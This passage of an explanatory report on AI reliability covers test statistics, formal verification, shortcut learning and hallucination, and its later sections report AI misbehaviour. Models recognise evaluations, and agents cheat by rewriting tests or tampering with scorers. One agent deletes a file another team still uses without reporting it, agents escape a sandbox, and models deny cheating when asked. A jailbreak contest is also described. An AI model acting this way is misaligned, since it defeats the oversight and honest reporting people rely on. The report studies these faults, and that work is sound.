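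Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, found a partial solution. The amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs, so a system that receives few inputs in service and runs quickly in tests needs far less time. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months. This partly applies to language models, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But someone also has to decide whether each answer is right. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, checking three million answers takes about 125 working years. Developers therefore often use another model as the grader, and a grader that misses half of the failures doubles the upper bound that the tests can place on the failure rate.

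Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by a different argument. They showed that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for t hours without failure should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of a thousand more, but very little evidence about whether the program would last a million.

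Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain rarely cause failures. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

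Engineers who claim more reliability than their tests can show need good reasons for confidence before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who expects a median of a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of testing essentially has to start with that belief. In older branches of engineering, it can come from simple designs, well-understood theory and small changes to products with a long record. Aviation relies on such evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours does not cover software faults, so DO-178C specifies a disciplined process rather than three billion hours of testing.

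There is much less of this prior evidence for a foundation model. Its individual weights are not traceable to requirements, and each new model can differ from the last in ways its developer did not plan.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is a good test case because everyone agrees on what a crash is and human drivers provide a benchmark. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven.

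| Claim | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. At the time, a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to prove the easiest claim about deaths and about 500 years to prove the hardest. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove cars safe by test-driving them before sale.

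*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* objects that regulators need to know only that a self-driving car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, and do not need proof that it is better. Regulators treat teenagers who have just passed a driving test in roughly this way. This is a fair point about policy, and Kalra and Paddock allow that answering this question could take fewer miles. But it gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, and regulators have better grounds for doing that with a teenager, because they have the records of millions of earlier teenage drivers.

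Driverless fleets have since covered the distance on public roads. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have over the same mileage, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. The second figure implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Because the count is so small, a standard confidence interval around it runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be as low as 85%.

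The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently checked the record over a shorter period. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that, over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because the others do not publish their mileage.

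These results are consistent with the arithmetic. Injuries are common enough for Waymo to show an improvement, and large differences take fewer miles to detect than the 20% difference in RAND's example. Waymo acknowledges that it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, even though its total is almost exactly RAND's minimum of 275 million. The company gathered this evidence by carrying passengers among other road users, after deciding on other grounds that the cars were safe enough. In a December 2025 mailing-list message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who reworked RAND's calculation wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove and still depend heavily on how confident people were before the driving began.

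Waymo's figures apply only to conditions like those in which it drove. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped. Waymo also pools the miles from successive software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each release. The total therefore describes the programme's record better than it describes the software in today's cars.

### How advanced AI strains the assumptions

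The 3/n bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, the tests are independent, and the system stays the same throughout. Advanced AI makes all three conditions hard to meet.

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a reliability figure applies to a program only in a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to convert it into a figure for another environment. Customers use general-purpose models in ways the developer never listed. Suppose that 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests, and that the model fails on half of them. Its failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the 1-in-1,000 target, and 2,995 clean tests would not reveal it. An average can also hide a higher failure rate for one group of people, so proving the target for each of ten groups takes 2,995 clean tests per group.

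Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, in which engineers deliberately create difficult conditions by corrupting an agent's memory, breaking its tools or planting misleading content. This finds failures much sooner than random sampling does. But to convert the failure rate under stress into the rate in use, testers must know how often each condition will arise.

Unlike aircraft software, models can also recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's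 internal signals of being tested, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

If a model recognises 80% of 2,995 tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 599 show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. The bound weakens from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. Restoring it with tests of the same kind would take about five times as many in total, and would be impossible if the model recognised all of them. More realistic tests, or samples of real use, address the cause because the model is less likely to recognise them as tests.

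Tests are not independent when many of them are versions of the same question. If 3,000 tests consist of 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and a model that fails one wording tends to fail them all, the tests provide evidence closer to that of 100 independent tests than 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%.

A change to the model, its instructions or its tools also creates a system that the earlier tests did not cover. Developers can easily repeat three thousand tests after an update, but they would struggle to run three million and check the answers again.

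### Why adding copies adds little

If one system cannot be shown to be reliable enough, an engineer might run three and take a majority vote. Hardware engineers do this successfully, because a worn-out part in one box has no effect on the others. If each of three versions is wrong on 1% of inputs, and they fail independently, at least two are wrong together on only 0.03%:

3p² − 2p³ = 3 × 0.0001 − 2 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003

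Software errors come from design, and different versions tend to share them. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written from one specification and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens even when programming teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, that suggests the input is hard and the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

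Copies of a single model are a more extreme case, since they have identical weights. If a model errs on 1% of questions, and half of those errors are on questions it always gets wrong, a vote among any number of copies still fails on at least 0.5% of questions. Voting can remove random errors, but not those of an agent that always fails the same ten tasks. Pan and colleagues report a strong tendency for agents built on the same model to fail together, and advise engineers not to multiply components' failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

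Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

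A team also can't easily prove that its versions are independent. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the team would conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification uses proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. An engineer specifies a property and a set of inputs, then uses a tool to try to prove that the property holds for every input in the set, including inputs no tester would think of.

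The simplest method pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Take a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. To find the smallest possible output, the tool takes the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. The opposite choice gives the largest output, 1.2. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so leaves this range unchanged. The range from 0.6 to 1.2 becomes an input to the next layer, and the tool repeats the process through the last layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, the network answers "stop sign" for every input in the set.

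Ranges calculated this way always include every possible value, but they are often far too wide because the method doesn't track how values are related. If a later neuron subtracts our value from a copy of itself, the result is always zero, but the calculated range is −0.6 to 0.6. After many layers, the range may be too wide to prove anything. Better tools track how each neuron depends on the original inputs. They also split the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU outputs zero, and the number of cases can double with every neuron.

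*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One verified property was that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Recent tools such as α,β-CROWN handle image classifiers with millions of weights, and some competition problems use networks with more than 100 million. Frontier language models are thousands of times larger still. For the larger image classifiers, the usual property is that tiny changes to a particular picture do not change its label, which is a much weaker claim than that the label is correct.

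Even a tool that could handle a frontier model would need a precisely defined property to prove. The aircraft property can be written down because "near" and "from the left" are ranges of numbers. To verify that an assistant gives correct advice, somebody would have to define every question a user might ask and every correct answer to it. The right answer may depend on the user's circumstances, on current law, or on facts that nobody has. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, acknowledge that their mathematical framework may not cover such tasks, where information is incomplete and behaviour can't be clearly divided into right and wrong.

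### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way around part of this problem. It argues that tests cannot provide enough assurance for very capable systems in critical roles, and that developers should aim for quantitative guarantees. In its approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

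Engineers may not have to verify a large network itself if they can check a proof about what it produces. For example, a powerful model could design a controller for a power grid and supply a proof that the controller keeps voltages within limits. A much simpler program would check the proof and reject the design if the proof failed, so the engineers would not need to understand or trust the model.

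Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, while the harms people worry about happen in the physical world. For instance, nobody has a model of human biology accurate enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, and nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail to use such a model. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same objection to proofs about software in 1993. Mechanical engineers allow for errors in their models by making a bridge stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no obvious equivalent.

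Supporters can reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that a cautious model only has to overestimate the danger. This reply works where the physics is well understood, as in a power grid or a chip. But for a general assistant, a world model cautious enough to cover everything users might do with an answer would rule out nearly every answer. The critics have the stronger argument about general-purpose AI, but not about narrow systems.

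AI-written proofs have reduced the labor of verification. Proving that the seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of C code, matched its specification took roughly 20 person-years in the 2000s. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. Littlewood and Strigini worried that people and tools would make mistakes in proofs, but a small, trusted checker removes most of that worry, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. They also worried that a proof covers a formal description and not the actual product. That problem is as serious as it was in 1993, because an AI system can prove that software meets a badly chosen specification just as quickly as a good one.

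These proofs are therefore most useful for the ordinary software around a model. A bank could prove that its payment tool never transfers more than a set limit without a person's approval, whatever an agent asks it to do. The proof would not depend on the agent's weights, so it would still hold if the bank replaced the model but kept the same payment tool. It would not show that the agent had chosen the right recipient.

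## Why trained networks fail in ways that tests miss

Buyers have to judge a model's own decisions by testing, but more tests will not always help. Some failures come from how developers train networks, and the usual tests are poorly suited to finding them.

Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius (2019) explain in *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* that networks are hard to test because, without a detailed specification, there is "no simple definition of a bug". Developers typically train on about 70% of their data and test on the other 30%. Both parts come from the same distribution, so the test measures how well the network handles new data similar to its training data.

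### Training runs that differ only by chance

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary details, rather than the data, determine which of these networks the developer gets. One such detail is the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier with far more pretraining data, changing only the random details of the final training. They tested all the copies on ordinary pictures and on digitally damaged ones. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies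 in brackets.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The ResNet copies scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores on pixelated ones were spread more than 20 times as widely. With that spread, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about ten points apart. Scores on ordinary pictures did not predict which copies would do well on damaged ones, so picking the top scorer would not have helped. BiT did much better on average, but its copies also varied far more on damaged pictures than on ordinary ones.

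The same team trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. Two of the copies had nearly identical confidence scores on images from the four camera types in the training data, but markedly different scores on images from a fifth type. A hospital using the fifth type could discover the difference only by testing on its own images. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, a provider could declare the same accuracy for both copies.

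These were small networks by today's standards, and scale seems to help language models somewhat. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models with different seeds diverge during training. Those of larger models later partly converge again, while those of smaller models never do. Predictions of rare words are also less stable than predictions of common ones. This matters for drug names and technical terms, which are mostly rare words.

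Chance also affects safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models and found that which hostile prompts succeed depends much more on the individual pretraining run than on its data. Fixing the seed does not solve this, because when the team repeated one run with its original seed on other hardware, the new model resembled the original barely more than a model trained with a different seed did.

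Frontier pretraining runs are so long that developers seldom repeat one to see how much chance affected the result. They also tend to compare training methods using very few runs, which can be misleading. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and found that changing the random seed moved the scores more than any of its changes to the data or method. It estimates that confirming even its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version.

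The main remedy so far is the stress test, which checks a behaviour that the held-out test does not cover. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for every behaviour an application requires. They also suggest that developers could train networks to have these behaviours without losing accuracy on the held-out test. Both remedies, like formal verification, depend on someone listing the required behaviours.

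### Cues that stop working

Under underspecification, chance determines which cues a network uses. In other cases the data favours the wrong cue, and the network is likely to learn it in every training run. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It does harm when the conditions of use differ from those of training (a distribution shift) and the cue stops working.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. Suppose a data set contains 500 cancerous lesions and 500 harmless ones, and doctors have marked 450 of the cancerous ones and 50 of the harmless ones. A network that relies only on ink will score 90% on a held-out test. If a clinic uses the network before a doctor has seen the patient, there will be no ink, so the network will classify every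 cancerous lesion as harmless.

This shortcut raises a network's score on the held-out test. Doctors may have based their marks on information missing from the photograph, such as the patient's history. A network that ignored the ink would then score lower than one that used it, and a developer who selects for accuracy would discard the better network.

Networks can lose much of their accuracy when photographs show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, a shift that gives people little trouble. On ObjectNet, a collection of such photographs, the ResNet copies averaged 25.9%, compared with 75.9% on the standard test, and BiT scored 52.0%, compared with 86.2%. The comparison is rough because ObjectNet covers only 113 of the standard test's categories.

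Randomly splitting one data set into training and test portions is convenient, but it guarantees that both contain the same shortcuts. With a foundation model, nobody can inspect all the training text for misleading cues. Conditions also change after release, so Santhanam and colleagues regard monitoring, which many ordinary programs can do without, as compulsory for AI. But the inputs a system receives in use don't come with correct answers, so someone has to supply them before the developer can measure accuracy or retrain.

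Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Broader training data.** BiT's accuracy on ObjectNet was twice ResNet's, although BiT was also a larger network.
- **Data from several settings.** Training methods can look for relationships that hold in every hospital, for example, and ignore those that hold in only one.
- **Paired tests.** A tester changes one detail of an input and checks whether the answer changes when it should not. Comparing photographs of the same lesion with and without ink would expose the shortcut, provided that somebody suspected it.

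### Guessing instead of abstaining

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their explanation begins with pretraining. Many facts follow a pattern that a model can learn, but birthdays do not, and a model that has not seen a particular birthday can only guess it. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a model will produce errors after pretraining:

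error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes in telling valid statements from false ones) − corrections

The corrections are small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and when the model is well calibrated, which pretraining encourages. The paper also builds on an idea of Alan Turing's, using the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the data is correct.

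Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score than abstaining, even at p = 0.01.

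Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on those 30 and gets six right, so it scores 76 and ranks higher despite giving users 24 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t, states it in the question and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score of a guess becomes

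p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model earns more by abstaining whenever its confidence is below the threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 30% sure | Expected score, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

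The paper misprints the penalty at 75% as 2. With a one-point penalty, the cautious model in the example still scores 70, while the guesser drops to 76 − 24 = 52.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, scores answers out of ten, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with some invented details. Kalai and colleagues argue that another specialised hallucination test will not help developers much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the leading benchmarks.

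The proposal relies on models being able to detect when they are likely to be wrong, and evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's data for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. But the agents in the Princeton study were often little better than chance at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Search tools reduce made-up answers by supplying facts, but grading answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

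Models still seldom abstain. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a November study of five language models, reports that they answered 98.3% of complete factual questions, and that 39.1% of those answers were wrong. When the researchers removed the detail that identified what each question was about, the models asked for clarification only 33.7% of the time, and 52.0% of the answers they gave were wrong. They also missed 57.4% of questions on specialist subjects, compared with 34.0% of general ones. The exact rates depend on the choice of questions, but a model is plainly guessing when it answers a question whose subject is missing.

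### Passing the check without doing the job

When an automatic check sets the score in reinforcement learning, a trick that satisfies the check gets the same score as a real solution. If a model fixes a difficult bug in 1% of its attempts and passes by rewriting the tests in another 3%, three quarters of the successes that training reinforces will be cheats. Researchers call this reward hacking, and NIST, the US standards institute, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

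Ordinary tests are especially bad at finding this fault because they count a successful cheat as a pass. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. In the other passes they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files.

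Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures cheating directly by giving 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reporting the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and the testers ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

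| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

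With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Rates also differ widely within single companies. Google sells one model that cheats in 8.0% of runs and another that cheats in 62.8%, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5.

Developers can therefore make cheating much less frequent with current training methods, and a company that releases a model with a rate above 50% has either not looked for the problem or has accepted it. It is unclear from the figures which choices matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic may write better training tasks, catch more cheats before they earn a reward, or train against cheating afterwards. A low score may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private,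 which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs, an agent performing 1,000 similar tasks a day would cheat about eight times a day. Rates depend heavily on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents running on six frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

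Telling models not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated, and the instructions increased cheating in four of the 22. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated isn't dependable either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most denied it when asked.

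Inspecting a model's work seems more promising than adding tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model acting as judge detected clear cases of cheating very well, while extra hidden tests added little. Models often make cheating easier to detect by writing down what they are doing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit written rationale. However, if developers use such a judge during training, the model can learn to fool it too.

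### Hostile inputs

Random tests estimate how often a model fails on typical requests, but attackers search for the requests that make it fail. If a model fails on one ordinary request in a million, it will almost certainly pass 2,995 random tests. An attacker who finds the failing request can send it every time, so a low average failure rate does not limit how often an attacker will succeed.

In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, participants tried to get past the safeguards of 24 models. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance, somebody who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Skilled attackers probably need fewer attempts, since they learn from what failed. Contests like this one reveal worst-case behaviour better than random tests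 do, but they can't show that a model has no weaknesses left.

### What developers could change

Two of these problems are inherent in learning from data. No finite set of examples determines what a network will do on very different inputs, and developers cannot tell from examples alone which cues will still work next year or in another hospital. They can still learn much more about both problems than a held-out test shows by comparing several training runs, when resources allow, and by testing on data from the places where customers will use the system. Vulnerability to hostile inputs also seems partly inherent, since no model in the contest resisted every attack, but the difference between 0.3% and 11.4% shows that developers' efforts matter.

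Researchers disagree about how much hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can answer every possible input correctly. Kalai and colleagues object that a program with a list of known answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know" to everything else. These positions are compatible because the proof counts anything other than the right answer as a hallucination, including an abstention. Every model will lack some answers, but it can abstain instead of inventing them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly attributes some unavoidable errors to gaps in the data and further errors to grading that rewards guesses. Benchmark designers could change that grading without any technical advance, but a developer who trained for caution before they did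 would fall in the leaderboard rankings.

Cheating depends most on developers, who write the automatic checks, decide how closely to inspect the work that passes them, and choose whether to release a model that often cheats. Some opportunities to cheat will always exist, because no automatic check captures everything a customer wants.

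## Tracing a model back to its data and training decisions

A developer who finds that a model cheats, or that it diagnoses skin cancer from ink marks, needs to know which part of its training to change. This requires a record of the data and training decisions that went into the model, and a way to work out which of them caused the behaviour. Any developer could keep such a record today, but working out what caused a behaviour in a large model is still a research problem.

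### What a full record would hold

The record should let somebody who never worked on the model find out how it was made.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Collected data | Each source, its licence and date of collection, and the filters that removed documents |
| Generated data | The exact model that wrote it, the instructions that model received, and any later filtering |
| Code and settings | For each run, the version of the code, the loss function, step size, random seeds, software and hardware |
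| Graders | The instructions given to human raters, and the version and prompt of every model that scored answers |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training, each linked to the data used up to that point |
| Decisions | Who approved each data set, run and release, and on what evidence |

Aravantinos and Diehl define the learning configuration as the minimum information that, together with the training data and the architecture, determines the resulting network. They note that teams usually scatter this information across several files and easily lose track of which version of a data set produced which network. Even a complete configuration may not be enough to reproduce a network, since the same seed on different hardware can give a noticeably different model. Developers can't count on recreating checkpoints, so they have to save them.

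Records can also be wrong. PolyPythia is a public set of small language models built to study the effects of chance in training, and some of its models are supposed to differ in their random starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that these models had not used different seeds for those weights, so they had to train two replacements. If the models had been closed, only their developer could have caught the mistake.

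Several existing types of document cover parts of the record. A datasheet describes one data set, including why its creators made it, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses they advise against. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with such sheets. A model card summarizes a trained model's intended uses, test results and known limits. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data sets and software libraries in a product. If a listed item turns out to be faulty, a company can search its lists for every product that contains it.

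A team can complete a datasheet, a model card and a bill of materials and still be unable to explain a model. Datasheets and model cards are summaries, often written after the work is over. A bill of materials lists the components but doesn't explain why the team chose them or in what order it used them. All three usually omit abandoned runs and the graders used in post-training.

### Tracing decisions instead of weights

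Since nobody can say which requirement a weight serves, Aravantinos and Diehl proposed in 2018 that teams trace their engineers' decisions instead. Engineers find a good architecture and settings mostly by trial and error. The team would choose one metric, such as a score that penalises a missed pedestrian more than a false alarm. It would then link each version of the network to the previous one and record both versions' scores, so that a reviewer could check that each change was an improvement. A team that changed its metric halfway through would have to recheck the whole chain.

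Teams would also have to work out as they went how detailed to make the domain coverage model, which links each picture to one part of a setting. If thousands of pictures link to "roundabout", the category is too broad to justify any of them. If hardly any link to "roundabout in snow at night", it is probably too narrow, and the team will never fill all the categories like it.

Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a team could cheat by submitting only its final network and claiming it worked first time. They considered making teams start from a list of simple networks and add one layer at a time, but some designs work only once they have many layers. A full history could also reveal trade secrets to a company's partners. The SAFECOMP conference rejected the paper in 2019, and one reviewer correctly objected that linking data to requirements gives no confidence that the trained network will meet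 them. A record of rising scores has a related weakness, because learning to rely on surgical ink would also have raised the score.

The engineering organisations SAE and EUROCAE have since moved in a similar direction with a draft joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. According to *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), the draft starts from the conditions in which the whole system will operate, derives a narrower domain for the learned component, and then derives the data set from that domain. This is close to a domain coverage model. The draft may have taken the idea from elsewhere, since Aravantinos and Diehl noted that it overlaps with the "operational design domain" that engineers already used.

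The first public version of the standard has slipped from the second quarter of 2025, the date given in 2024, to December 2026, the target as of June 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has outlined a development process with added stages for training a model and verifying what it learned. Under this process, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes it, applicants must state numerical bounds on how well the network generalises and show that it behaves stably throughout its operating domain. This suits a small network that spots runways, but a foundation model has no such domain from which to derive its data.

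### Why developers' records fall short

Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the training data. The training data of OLMo 2, an open model that is small by frontier standards, contains about 3.2 billion documents. Checking one document per second, nonstop, would take a person about 100 years. Developers therefore rely on programs to filter web pages, many of which have no clear licence.

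Copyright suits give companies a reason to keep fewer records of their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who sued over pirated copies of their books. Such claimants need a precise list of sources, which probably helps explain why training data is among the subjects on which companies disclose least. But companies also have reasons to keep good records. They can use them to prove that they had a licence, and they may face penalties just for destroying records when they expect a lawsuit.

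To trace data that another model wrote, a developer also needs the record of that model, and perhaps of any model that wrote its training data. If the text came from another company's closed model, the developer can trace it no further than the company's name. Recent web pages also contain a great deal of unlabelled AI-written text.

AI agents now write much of the training code. Version-control software, which stores every change to a program, may list an agent's change under the name of the engineer whose account it used. The reason for the change is in the log of the agent's session, which the company may not keep. An engineer who approves thousands of lines a day may not know what all of them do. Companies could fix most of these problems by storing the agent's version, its instructions and the reviewer's name with each change.

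Some researchers already report part of what AI models contributed to their code. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing training data, names the Claude models that helped with the programming, lists the kinds of work they did and states that people specified the experiments and reviewed the output. Readers still can't tell which lines the models wrote.

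### OLMo's public record

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes the data for its OLMo models as well as the weights. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, list what went into OLMo-2-32B-Instruct:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data | 81 million | 34 billion |
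| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

A developer can keep and publish a record of more than four trillion tokens, so size is a poor excuse for not having one. The institute risks less by publishing than a company whose data is a trade secret, but a commercial developer could keep the same record privately and show it to an auditor. Publishing a web page does not settle whether anyone had permission to use it.

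### Estimating which data caused a behaviour

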